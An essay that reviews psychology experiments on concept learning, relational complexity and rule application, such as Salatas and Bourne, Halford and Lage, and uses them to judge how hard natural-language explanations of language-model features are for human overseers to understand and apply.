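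People get better at these problems with practice. Haygood and Bourne gave people five problems in a row, and those who knew the relevant properties seemed to improve on "and" problems and then level off. In 1968, Bourne and Guy saw a similar pattern over six problems. Miller points out that neither study tested this statistically. In Miller's experiment, some people solved six "and" problems before starting on "or". Those who had to find only the rule then needed 7.1 choices on average, compared with 10.4 for people who started with "or". Miller didn't control for general warm-up, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement had to do with logic. But in this condition, "or" lost most of its extra difficulty after six "and" problems, which suggests that the difficulty isn't a fixed limit.

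### The same form with the labels swapped

Feldman's explanation is that "and" and "or" are one logical form. With two yes-or-no properties there are four possible objects. "Small and black" picks out one of them and leaves three. "Small or black" picks out three and leaves one, the large white object. And "large and white" is itself a conjunction. In general,

not (a or b) = (not a) and (not b)

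so learning "small or black" amounts to learning "large and white" with the answer buttons reversed. Both have two literals. What differs is whether the name goes to the smaller group or the larger one, and Feldman's amoeba experiment found that people do better when the smaller group has the name. Feldman notes that earlier research had looked almost exclusively at concepts with two properties, where "and" always names the smaller group and "or" the larger. Psychologists had concluded that logical complexity couldn't explain difficulty, since two equally complex rules were unequally hard. On Feldman's account, they had overlooked the labels.

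Goodwin and Johnson-Laird object that this is an extra assumption, which the theory needs only because counting literals doesn't distinguish "and" from "or". But if Feldman is right, "or" should be no harder than "and" for an overseer to understand in a feature explanation. Features are inactive on most text, so the "or" almost never names the larger group. For example, a feature that responds to numbers in dates or prices is inactive on the great majority of tokens. Any disjunction would then be acceptable as long as it is short and rarely true.

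An older experiment suggests this explanation is incomplete. In *Learning conceptual rules*, Salatas and Bourne (1974) told 96 students which two properties mattered, such as "large" and "triangle", and asked each to learn one of eight rules from slides. The four combinations (both properties, only the first, only the second, neither) appeared equally often. The table shows the average number of trials people needed before a run of 12 correct answers. L stands for "large" and T for "triangle".

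| Rule | Formula | Slides that fit | Mean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | L and T | 25% | 6.9 |
| at least one | L or T | 75% | 8.8 |
| large but not a triangle | L and not T | 25% | 32.5 |
| not both | not L or not T | 75% | 35.0 |
| exactly one | (L and not T) or (not L and T) | 50% | 40.3 |
| neither | not L and not T | 25% | 49.2 |
| if large, then a triangle | not L or T | 75% | 60.6 |
| both or neither | (L and T) or (not L and not T) | 50% | 66.4 |

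Six of these rules have two literals, and Feldman's theory treats all six as one form with different labels. Their averages range from 7 to 61 trials. Swapping the labels of "at least one" gives "neither", which should be easier under Feldman's theory because it describes the smaller group, but it took more than five times as many trials. The other two pairs fit the theory. "Both" was easier than "not both", and "large but not a triangle" was easier than "if large, then a triangle".

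The gap between "and" and "or" was small here, at 6.9 and 8.8 trials. Salatas and Bourne report that it wasn't significant, though with only 12 people per rule they could have missed a small difference. The hard rules were the ones with "not" in them. Salatas and Bourne's explanation is that people start the task expecting an "and" rule, as Bruner and his co-authors had already described. People assume that an object with both of the named properties belongs and that an object with neither doesn't. An "or" rule fits both assumptions, while a "neither" rule breaks both. When a rule broke one of these assumptions, people made about five times as many errors on the objects it applied to.

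Feldman's experiment with amoebas could not have shown this effect, because nobody told the participants which properties to look for, and each property had only two values, so "not large" meant the same as "small". Salatas and Bourne's objects had three values per property, so "not large" covered both medium and small. Feature explanations are more like Salatas and Bourne's objects, because they name properties in words and "not a date" covers nearly everything.

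This evidence bears on explanations with exclusions, like the one Han and colleagues wrote for the multithreading feature, "Active on lock-related code, but not on 'Sherlock'", which has the form L and not T. Adding an "unless" to an explanation may make it harder to understand than adding another "or" would. But the students had to work out the rule from feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how often readers would misapply a rule they were given.

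### One possibility or several

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird explain the difficulty of "or" by the number of possibilities a person has to keep in mind. In their theory, people represent a concept as a set of mental models, each standing for one way of belonging to it. People begin with a model for every kind of member, then drop any property that makes no difference. "Large and triangular" needs one model. "Large or triangular" starts with three: large triangles, large things that aren't triangles, and triangles that aren't large. Large things belong whatever their shape, so the first two models merge, leaving two. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, apply the same idea to everyday sentences. From "She left or hid", people can infer that it is possible she left and possible she hid.

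For Shepard's six types, the theory gives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 models. Like the corrected literal counts, it wrongly predicts that Types II and III are equally hard. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird combined it with Feldman's later measure, each explained some variance that the other missed, so the number of models doesn't fully explain difficulty.

Salatas and Bourne's results also fit this theory poorly. "Neither" was far harder than "at least one", even though it takes one model rather than two. The number of possibilities may still matter when nothing in the rule goes against expectation, but in that experiment it mattered less than the negations did.

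If the theory is right, an explanation should have few separate cases, and the length of each case matters less. "Three-digit numbers after a street name in a US address" has several literals but is only one case. Two or three cases would also be acceptable, and perhaps four, if working memory can hold about four chunks. That limit applies mainly to people who have to remember the explanation, since an overseer with the text on screen can go through the cases one at a time. The overseer can confirm that a feature should be active by finding one case that fits, but has to rule out every case to confirm that it should be inactive. A long "or" is therefore hardest for someone investigating why a warning feature didn't activate.

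The theory also predicts a kind of mistake that people make with a description they have just read, which brings it closer to an overseer's task. Consider this one:

It's red and it's square, or else it's red.

In a 2010 experiment, most participants said that the description "It's red and it's square, or else it's red" fits red squares and red things in general. It fits only red things that aren't square, because "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true, and both are true of a red square. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute the mistake to people picturing what makes each part true and forgetting that the other part then has to be false. People did much better with "It's red and it's green, or else it's red", because they know that a thing of one colour can't be both red and green, so they never picture that case.

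This sentence is contrived, and few feature explanations use "or else". But readers could make the same mistake whenever a writer means "one or the other but not both" and leaves them to work out the consequences. Listing the cases that count, here "red things that aren't square", would be safer.

### Alternatives that belong together

Piantadosi and colleagues found that some two-case disjunctions are easier than others, a difference that counting models doesn't predict. "Blue or green" was easier than "circle or blue", and "circle or triangle" was slightly easier even than the conjunction "circle and blue". They suggest that people find it easier to attend to one kind of property than to two.

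Their learning model captures this because, like the rational rules model, it favours reuse. At the start, size, shape and colour each have a probability of about 0.33. Once a formula includes a shape, the probability that the next property is also a shape rises to 0.43. "Circle or triangle" therefore counts as simpler than "circle or blue", even though both have two literals.

However, the objects came in only three colours, so "blue or green" was the same as "not yellow". Similarly, "circle or triangle" was the same as "not square". People could have learned a one-literal rule without thinking about a disjunction. The results for size suggest that this doesn't fully explain why some disjunctions were easier. "Small or medium" and "medium or large" were in the easiest third, while "small or large" was in the middle third. Each leaves out exactly one size, so all three should have been about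 equally easy if people were simply learning what to exclude. The harder one combines the two ends of the scale. Perhaps alternatives need to be next to each other as well as of the same kind, though three concepts are too few to be confident about that.

If coherence is what makes an "or" manageable, the number of alternatives matters less than what they have in common. "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday" has five cases, but a reader can replace them with "weekdays". The laboratory evidence covers only colours, shapes and sizes, so applying it to kinds of words is a plausible guess. Of these explanations, only coherence would count against "Japanese characters and specific English words", the label from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. The label is short, is true of few tokens and, on the surface, has two cases, so neither Feldman's account nor a count of mental models gives a reason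 to reject it. But nothing about Japanese characters helps a reader guess which English words belong with them.

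## How many things can a relational explanation tie together?

Some explanations depend on how a word relates to the words around it, whereas whether a word is a weekday depends only on that word. Counting literals or cases is a poor way to tell how hard these relational explanations are to follow. A *relational concept* depends on how things relate to one another, not only on the properties of one thing. *Relational Categories* (Gentner and Kurtz, 2005) contrasts categories such as cows and tulips, whose members share many properties, with categories such as carnivores and robbers. A shark and a weasel are both carnivores because they eat other animals, though they have little else in common.

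### Counting what a relation connects

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) defines a relation's *relational complexity* as the number of separate things it connects. "Is a dog" applies to one thing, "is bigger than" connects two, and a love triangle connects three. The proportion a/b = c/d connects four, because checking it requires all four numbers. Halford and his colleagues estimate that adults can process relations among about four things at once, and they describe this as a soft limit.

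The same counting method works for feature explanations. The table shows an invented explanation built up in steps and applied to the fragment "Dr Osei met Maria. Maria thanked Dr".

| The feature is active | Where in the fragment | What the reader has to relate |
|---|---|---|
| on a name | "Osei" and both uses of "Maria" | the word alone (1) |
| on a name that appeared earlier | the second "Maria" | the word and its earlier occurrence (2) |
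| when a name earlier followed the word now being read | the second "Dr" | the word, its earlier occurrence, and the name after that occurrence (3) |

The last explanation is only a few words longer than the first. Without a phrase like "the word now being read", it would be much longer, because it would need a separate case for "Dr", "Captain", and every other word in the vocabulary.

Some parts of language models track relations between items. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model read triples in which the third item repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). At the third item, one group of heads drew mostly on the first item in ABA triples and on the second in ABB triples. The phrase "the earlier item that this one repeats"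 describes what these heads mostly draw on, which no list of words could do.

Some relations among three things are easier to understand than others because they split into smaller relations. Halford and colleagues test for this by taking a relation apart and checking whether the parts recombine into the original. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. The game alone determines the place, so "who played what" and "what was played where" together contain all the information. If Mark also played soccer at the school, recombining the two smaller relations produces "John played soccer at the school", which isn't one of the facts. The relation no longer splits, so someone trying to understand it has to consider the player, game and place together.

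By this test, the third explanation in the table is easier than it looks. An overseer can find the last place the current word appeared, then check whether a name came next. Each step relates only two things, and with the text on screen, the overseer doesn't have to remember the rest.

### Where people lose track

To find the limit, researchers need problems that people can't break into smaller ones, such as statistical interactions. Suppose anger in a text raises a feature's activity in emails but lowers it in poems. The effect of anger depends on the type of text, which is a two-way interaction. If the pattern reverses whenever the writer is quoting someone, the interaction is three-way, and describing it requires all three variables.

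Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 academics problems with two to five interacting variables. Each problem consisted of bar graphs and an incomplete verbal description, which they had to complete to match the graphs. The participants were used to interpreting such data, but the variables were fictitious. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), an announcement of the study, explains that people normally get around their limits by chunking, which the unfamiliar variables made difficult.

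Accuracy, speed and confidence all fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Some said they kept losing information, even though they could still see the graphs. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process together.

The arithmetic shows how quickly these problems grow. If each variable has two values, written 0 and 1, and y is the height of a bar, a two-way interaction is a difference between differences:

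(y₁₁ − y₁₀) − (y₀₁ − y₀₀)

A three-way interaction is the difference between two of these expressions, so it involves eight bars. A four-way interaction involves 16, and a five-way interaction involves 32. Some of the difficulty of adding a variable may therefore come from having to keep track of twice as many bars, rather than from the variable itself.

The number four also depends on whether the outcome counts as a variable. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted it, so a three-way interaction connected four variables, the three causes and their effect. They had asked 30 academic staff and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way, which fitted a limit of four. The 2005 study left out the outcome and called a four-way interaction a structure of four variables. For a feature explanation,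 the outcome is whether the feature is active, so the limit could be three interacting conditions if the outcome counts as a variable, or four if it doesn't.

An overseer's task is often easier than the one in the experiment, where the academics had to describe the whole pattern. To judge one angry email that quotes nobody, the overseer only has to look up what the explanation implies for that combination. The experiment's task is more like judging whether a feature would be a reliable warning sign across many kinds of text.

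People who reach their limit don't always notice. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may switch to a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision. The 1998 paper compares this to analysing a three-way experiment two variables at a time, which finds most of the effects but misses the three-way interaction. An overseer who drops one condition from an explanation would also be right most of the time, so checking a few ordinary examples might not expose the mistake.

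### A different four in memory

Memory research also often gives a limit of about four, but that limit is on how many items people can store. *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), by the psychologist George Miller, is partly about a different limit, on how much information a person's judgement can convey about a stimulus, such as which of several tones has just sounded. As the number of possible tones grows, people make more errors, and eventually adding tones no longer increases the information their judgements convey. Miller called this ceiling the *channel capacity*. The older estimate that people can store about seven chunks comes from the same paper. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks.

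Someone can remember four names without knowing how the four people are related. Relating them is harder, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips use a count of combinations to show why. If each place in a relation has ten possible fillers, two separate relations, each between two things, allow 2 × 10² combinations, or 200. One relation among four things allows 10⁴, or 10,000. The four-way relation also links six pairs instead of two.

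Halford and colleagues partly based their limit of four on the memory research, by treating each thing in a relation as one chunk, so the similarity between the two limits is weaker evidence of a common cause than two independent findings would be. The limits could still have a common cause. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at a time. With longer lists, people made more errors, mostly by confusing the correct word with another on the list. They still knew which words they had seen, but had lost track of which belonged where. The twin study *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* found a correlation of 0.52 between reasoning and working memory, mostly due to genetic sources. That fits a shared limit on relating things, although much of the variation in each ability is not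 shared with the other.

When an overseer has the explanation on screen, the number of things they can relate at once limits them more than the number they can hold in memory. The academics failed on five-way interactions even with the graphs in front of them.

### Relations that people learn well

Relational rules are not hard in general, despite these limits. *Beyond Boolean logic* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2010), a smaller forerunner of the 108-concept study, tested 381 participants on 12 concepts. Participants saw sets of four objects that varied in size, colour, shape and background, and had to identify which ones were "wudsy". Most of the relational concepts were learnable from examples.

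Some people in the larger study seem to have settled on a simpler rule that was nearly right. To check whether that happened here too, the researchers looked at the cases in the second half of the experiment where the simpler rule and the target rule disagreed. When the target was "larger than all other objects", every participant followed it more often than the simpler rule "size 4 or more" (the largest size was 5). But when the target was "one of the largest objects", only 36% followed it more often than the simpler rule "size 5". The rest may have learned a fixed size instead of comparing the objects.

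Concepts were harder to learn when they added one more thing to keep track of. People learned "the unique largest blue object" more easily than "the same shape as the unique largest blue object". To apply the first rule, a person compares an object with the other blue ones. To apply the second, the person has to find the largest blue object and then compare its shape with that of a third object, the one being judged. Even late in the experiment, only about half of participants mostly followed the second rule rather than "the same shape as the largest object", which leaves out the colour.

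Almost everyone failed to learn two of the 12 concepts. In one, every object in the set was wudsy if the set contained a triangle, and otherwise none was. The other worked the same way, except that the set had to contain a single blue object. Yet a feature explanation of this form, such as "active on every word of a text that mentions a triangle", seems easy to understand. People probably had trouble thinking of such a rule, not understanding it, since they expect an object's label to depend on that object.

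Several of these rules use quantifiers such as "all" or "some". Kemp (2009), in *Quantification and the language of thought*, compared quantifying over objects with quantifying over properties. Twenty adults each learned ten ways to divide eight cards into two groups of four. For some participants, each card showed one square that could have a border, dots and a slash in any combination. For the others, each card showed three squares, and each square either had its mark or didn't. The ten divisions had the same structure in both versions. For example, "at least two of the three marks are present" in the one-square version became "at least two of the three squares have their mark" in the three-square version.

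Without quantification, the rule that a square has at least two of three features takes five literals: dots with a border or a slash, or a border with a slash. When the rule is that at least two of three squares are marked, quantifying over the squares shortens it to two basic claims: for every square, some square is different from it and is marked. The rule "one or three" takes ten literals without quantification and four basic claims with it. It has the structure of Type VI, the hardest of the six classic category types.

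The versions differed most on these two rules, both of which were relatively easier with three squares. A language that allows quantification over objects but not properties predicted learning times well in both versions, with correlations of 0.84 for one square and 0.83 for three. A language with only "and", "or" and "not" did equally well for one square, but its correlation for three was only 0.27. A language that allows quantification over both objects and properties had a correlation of 0.26 for one square, because it predicted that the two rules would be easy there too. Of people's written descriptions of these rules, 18 of 20 mentioned counting or quantifiers in the three-square version, compared with 3 of 20 in the one-square version.

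The 108-concept study had too few participants for its exact correlations to deserve much weight, but it also found that people rarely use quantification over properties. An explanation such as "active when at least two of the speakers are angry" should therefore be easier to understand than "active on a word with at least two of these properties: foreign, capitalised, in quotation marks", although the two have similar literal counts. The shortest formula isn't the best wording either, since almost anyone would prefer "at least two squares are marked" to Kemp's two basic claims.

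### Categories with no relation in common

In Kemp's rules, as in most of Piantadosi and colleagues', one statement covers every member. Kittur, Hummel and Holyoak (2004), in *Feature- vs. Relation-Defined Categories*, tested categories in which no single relation does. Students sorted pictures of computer chips into "math" and "graphics" chips. Each picture contained an octagon and a square. In a typical member of one category, the octagon was bigger than the square, darker, above it and in front of it, but every chip that students trained on broke the pattern in one respect:

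| Chip | Relations of the octagon to the square | Shared by all chips so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bigger, darker, above | bigger, darker, above |
| 2 | darker, above, in front | darker, above |
| 3 | bigger, above, in front | above |
| 4 | bigger, darker, in front | none |

Kittur and colleagues predicted that people learn relational categories by keeping only what the examples have in common. If so, people should be left with nothing when no single relation holds for every example. For some participants, the researchers left one chip out of the training so that one relation held for all the others. Other participants learned categories based on properties, such as the exact size of the octagon, with or without one property that every member shared.

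All 25 students in those other conditions learned their categories within 600 trials. When no relation held for every member of a category, only five of seven students did, and they needed significantly more trials. The paper calls this a catastrophic failure, which is too strong because most of the group succeeded. The evidence that lacking a common element hurts the learning of relations more than the learning of properties was also only marginally significant.

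The successful students usually reported a rule based on one or two relations, plus a couple of memorised exceptions. Only one worked out the actual rule, that a chip needs at least three of the four relations. Kittur and colleagues suggest that working memory could explain the difficulty, as well as the search for something in common. Each relation connects two shapes, so keeping track of four relations at once would exceed a limit of about four items.

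This is mainly a problem for whoever has to find the explanation. A researcher who searches a feature's strongest examples for a shared relation may find none and conclude that the feature is meaningless. But if someone has already written "at least three of these four relations hold", an overseer can check the relations one by one, without having to consider all four together.

### The relations that automated methods can express

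Most automated methods can express few relations. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, observe that analyses of sparse-autoencoder features rely almost entirely on lists of the most activating tokens or on the features' decoder weights. They add one relation, nearness, by drawing a graph for each feature that connects tokens which often occur close together around its strong activations. In a small demonstration on GPT-2 Small, this grouped features into families, such as code-like templates, that comparing decoder weights had missed. But a reader who knows only that two tokens are near each other can't tell which came first or whether one repeats the other.

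Other methods describe a word's grammatical position or context. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests features against concepts that pair a word with a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) introduces a structured explanation language with terms for exact tokens, forms of a word, categories of meaning and the surrounding context. None of these terms means "the same word as before", which the invented feature needs from its second step on. *Semantic Regexes* suggests that future languages could describe attention heads.

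Programs are already more expressive, since a few lines of Python can express "the word after the last occurrence of this one". In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that reproduce which tokens attention heads draw on. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of three models, with a median overlap of up to 70% between predicted and real patterns on a set of simple stories. But a few lines of Python can also connect far more positions than a person could follow, and matching a head's behaviour is no evidence that people will understand the program.

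*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) explains image classifiers with spatial relations, as in "a teapot and not a vase, because the spout is right of the handle". This relation connects only two parts, so it is easy to apply, but it holds only for teapots that face right. Experts found that explanations combining pictures and relations helped them assess a classifier more than either kind alone did.

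### Short explanations that connect too much

A relation can make an explanation much shorter but still too hard to use. Halford, Wilson and Phillips give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine familiar words, but a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. "The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept" is longer but much easier to understand, because each clause connects at most two people.

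The same rewriting helps with any feature explanation that can be split into steps. "Find the last time this word appeared; the feature is active if a name came next" is better for overseers than a compressed version that leaves them to work out the steps.

Splitting an explanation into cases helps less when the conditions interact. "Anger raises activity in emails and lowers it in poems, but the reverse when the writer is quoting someone" is a short sentence, but it describes a three-way interaction. A writer could lay it out as four cases, one for each combination of text type and quotation. With two more conditions of the same kind, the sentence would still fit on a couple of lines, but it would cover 16 cases and describe a five-way interaction, the level at which the academics in Halford's study did no better than chance.

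## How long a rule can people apply once it is given to them?

The academics who did no better than chance on five-way interactions had to work out a whole pattern and describe it. An overseer more often has a finished explanation and a single case to judge. Several experiments have put people in roughly that position. The apparent harm from longer explanations depends on whether the researchers measured people's response times, mistakes or preferences.

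### Meals and medicines for aliens

The experiments with fictional aliens in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* most closely match an overseer's task. Each explanation was a *decision set*, a list of lines that each lead from a condition to a recommendation, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". Participants saw three facts about an alien, looked for the line that fitted, and consulted a dictionary that listed which foods counted as dairy. They then answered a simulation, verification or counterfactual question. A parallel set of experiments used identical logic but replaced the weather and moods with symptoms and the foods with drugs, to make the decisions feel riskier.

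Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one aspect at a time. To test size, they used decision sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with two or five terms in each recommendation. To test repetition, they kept the sets at six lines and varied how many times each condition appeared, from two to five.

They also varied the number of new concepts (one, three or five). *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study that tested only verification, gives the example of an alien that is "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. Half of the questions defined each concept on its own line and then used its name in the rules. In the other half, the full definition, such as "checking the news or coughing", was written out wherever the rules needed it.

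Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Everyone practised on three questions, and anyone who made a mistake got three more. The analysis included only people who answered all three questions in either set correctly, which left between 52 and 70 people per experiment, or 367 of the 900.

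### The cost in seconds

The table shows how much each change added to the time people took, counting only correct answers.

| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| one more term in each recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| one more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| one more repetition of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

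The two results about concepts were significant in both domains after a correction for multiple tests. The effect of repetition was not significant in either domain. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one, which Lage and colleagues say was the recipe domain, but their p-values suggest it was the medicine domain.

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The comparison is a little uneven. Readers could skip a line that didn't fit the alien, so an extra line mostly gave them more to scan. But they had to work out every extra concept, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions about concepts so that nobody could answer without using all of them.

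If this carries over to feature explanations, an overseer who can spot the case that applies needs little effort to use a list of ten. The alien questions required people to find the right line, so they don't measure how hard it is to rule out all ten cases when a feature has stayed inactive.

Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. One explanation they offer is that a name spreads the answer over two lines, one that defines the concept and one that uses it. The names may also have been unhelpful because nothing about "windy" reminds a reader of coughing. This result counts against inventing a label in a feature explanation and defining it elsewhere, but not against using a familiar name such as "weekdays", which needs no definition.

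In the pilot studies, longer recommendations slowed people down, but it made no significant difference whether the extra length came from "and" or from "or". This fits the idea that the old finding that "or" is harder than "and" is mainly about discovering a rule, and that "or" is not especially hard to apply. However, Lage and colleagues give no figures for the comparison.

A few extra seconds per explanation add up over an audit. If each explanation contained five unfamiliar concepts instead of one, and this added 24 seconds each time, applying 200 explanations once each would take an overseer another 80 minutes.

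### Why accuracy held up

The type of question had a significant effect on accuracy, but none of the changes to the rules did. People got counterfactual questions wrong more often than simulation questions. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high for counterfactual questions, so someone who is right 95% of the time on simulation would be right about 80% of the time on counterfactuals. The counterfactual questions also took between 9 and 21 seconds longer, at least as much time as eight extra lines added.

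Longer rules may do more harm than these results suggest, because the participants analyzed were good at applying rules and could take as long as they liked. The analysis left out more than half of the recruits, most of them because they couldn't or wouldn't answer three practice questions correctly. When Lage and colleagues imposed time limits in their pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply, because people preferred to guess as the time ran out. So a rule that takes a careful reader ten seconds longer to apply may lead a hurried reader to answer wrongly.

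The experiments also stopped at ten lines, and accuracy may have fallen even within that range. As recommendations grew from two terms to five, the estimated odds of a correct answer fell by about a third in both domains. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but that does not show that the extra terms had no effect.

### Unpacking a rule

Psychologists had already linked how hard a rule is to find with how long it takes to use. Bradmetz and Mathy (2008), in *Response times seen as decompression times in Boolean concept use*, compare learning to compression. A learner compresses a set of examples into a short rule, then has to unpack the rule for every new object.

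Their model treats working memory as a group of agents that each hold one piece of information about the object. The complexity of a concept is the amount of communication the agents need to decide whether the object belongs to it. If the rule is "small and black" and size is checked first, a large object can be rejected on size alone. A small object's colour must also be checked, so small objects should take longer to classify.

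Bradmetz and Mathy timed 65, 49 and 84 students in three experiments with concepts of two or three properties. The best-fitting version of the model assumes that people process one piece of information at a time in a fixed order. It fitted better than a model in which people compare each object with remembered examples.

This is some reason to think that the results of the learning experiments also hold for people who already have the rule. If the same structure governs both learning and applying a rule, concepts that are slow to learn should also be slow to apply. However, these students had learned the rules from examples and were working from memory, and nobody tested them on more than three properties.

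The result also suggests that, if overseers check conditions in the order they read them, feature explanations should start with the condition that rules out the most inputs. "Numbers in dates or prices, but not years" lets a reader reject most words immediately because they aren't numbers. "Not years, and part of a date or price, and a number" has the same meaning, but almost every word passes the first condition, so the reader has to check at least one more.

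### When every term counts

Length was more damaging in an experiment where people couldn't skip the parts that didn't apply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict the output of a model that priced New York apartments. The short version of the model used two properties:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

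The long version kept these terms and added six more, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions predicted the same rounded price. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price. After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

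People who saw the short formula made the smallest errors, and those who saw the long formula made the largest, doing worse than even people who saw no formula. This pattern appeared in a first experiment with 1,250 participants and again in a second with 750, where the prices were closer to those in the rest of the country. The researchers hadn't planned to single out the long formula, but the difference was large both times.

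Two differences probably explain why length caused errors here but mainly delays in the alien experiments. First, every term of a weighted sum affects every answer, so a longer formula always means more arithmetic, whereas only one line of a decision set may matter for a given alien. Second, the apartment participants probably made less effort. They received a flat payment and had to answer only one multiple-choice question about the model before starting, so many may have estimated by eye.

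If the first explanation is right, the length of a feature explanation matters less than how much of it a reader must use to judge one example. A feature explanation with ten separate cases could then be easier to apply than one with five conditions that must all hold, or one in which the feature's activity rises with formality, falls with sentence length and rises again near a quotation.

Understanding the formula also didn't make people follow it more closely. Their own price estimates followed the short, visible formula no more closely than the long, hidden one, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

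Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would catch a bad prediction. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted a price of about $1.5 million because its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The number of terms in the formula mattered much less, with no significant effect in the first experiment and a borderline one in the second.

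The researchers attribute the missed errors to information overload. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In a fourth, some participants saw a warning about the unusual number of bathrooms, which also removed the difference. These results suggest that people had been looking at the formula instead of the apartment. A shorter formula would not necessarily have helped, since even the two-term version in the fourth experiment made errors harder to catch when there was no warning.

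### How many things people can recognise

The conditions in the alien rules were easy to check because each question listed the facts. Overseers often have to judge for themselves whether a condition holds. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with photographs. Its explanations described how a model recognises scenes such as bedrooms from visual concepts such as beds and lamps. Each concept present in a photograph raises or lowers a scene's score, and the model should choose the scene with the highest score.

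The researchers divided 125 people into four groups. Three of the groups ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they could see in each photograph, while the software updated the scores of four possible scenes.

| Concepts to check | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Correct scenes, based on their ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
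| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |

People took longer over longer lists but spent less time on each concept, from 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts to 1.4 seconds with 32. They also missed more of the concepts that were present, yet the proportion of scenes they got right barely changed. Perhaps the additional concepts made up for the ones they missed. The groups had only about 30 people each and their members varied widely, so the experiment could also have failed to detect a moderate decline.

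The low accuracy is more informative than the flat trend. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would have produced the right scene, and the software did all the arithmetic. More than a third of the answers were still wrong, and all the errors came from misjudging whether a concept was present. A fourth group, which saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of a list of concepts, chose correctly 60.0% of the time and needed only 11.6 seconds. An explanation with eight short conditions can therefore fail overseers simply because the conditions are hard to recognise.

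Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their performance data can't establish that limit, because nobody worked with a longer list and recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts. They base the number largely on participants' preferences, which don't measure how many concepts people can use correctly. After the task, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the one they preferred. The most popular choice was 16, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%, while only 6% chose 64.

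### What a longer explanation buys

Most of these experiments gave people long and short explanations that were equally accurate, so length appeared to have only drawbacks. In practice, writers usually lengthen an explanation to make it more faithful. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) varied complexity and accuracy separately.

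Their main experiment used a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1 for an AI agent that crosses it. The explanation was a coloured map that merged the squares into between one and eight groups. Write X for a square, Z for its group and Y for its reward. The complexity of the map is the amount of information that the groups carry about the squares:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about which group a random square belongs to, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the square is known. If every square belongs to exactly one group, the second term is zero. A map with a single group then has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups give 1 bit, and eight equal groups would give 3. To produce good maps, the researchers used software that maximises

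I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z)

The first term measures how much the groups reveal about the rewards, and β sets how heavily to penalise complexity. The researchers also made poor maps, such as vertical strips that ignored the rewards, so that two equally complex maps could differ in accuracy. They measured inaccuracy as distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts each square's reward from its group.

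Across 45 people, each extra bit of complexity raised reported workload by about 40% of the workload reported for a map with no information. The increase was clear when the rewards were scattered at random (a correlation of 0.53), but weaker and not significant when neighbouring squares had similar rewards (0.23). That difference could be chance, or eight groups may be less work when they form an orderly pattern.

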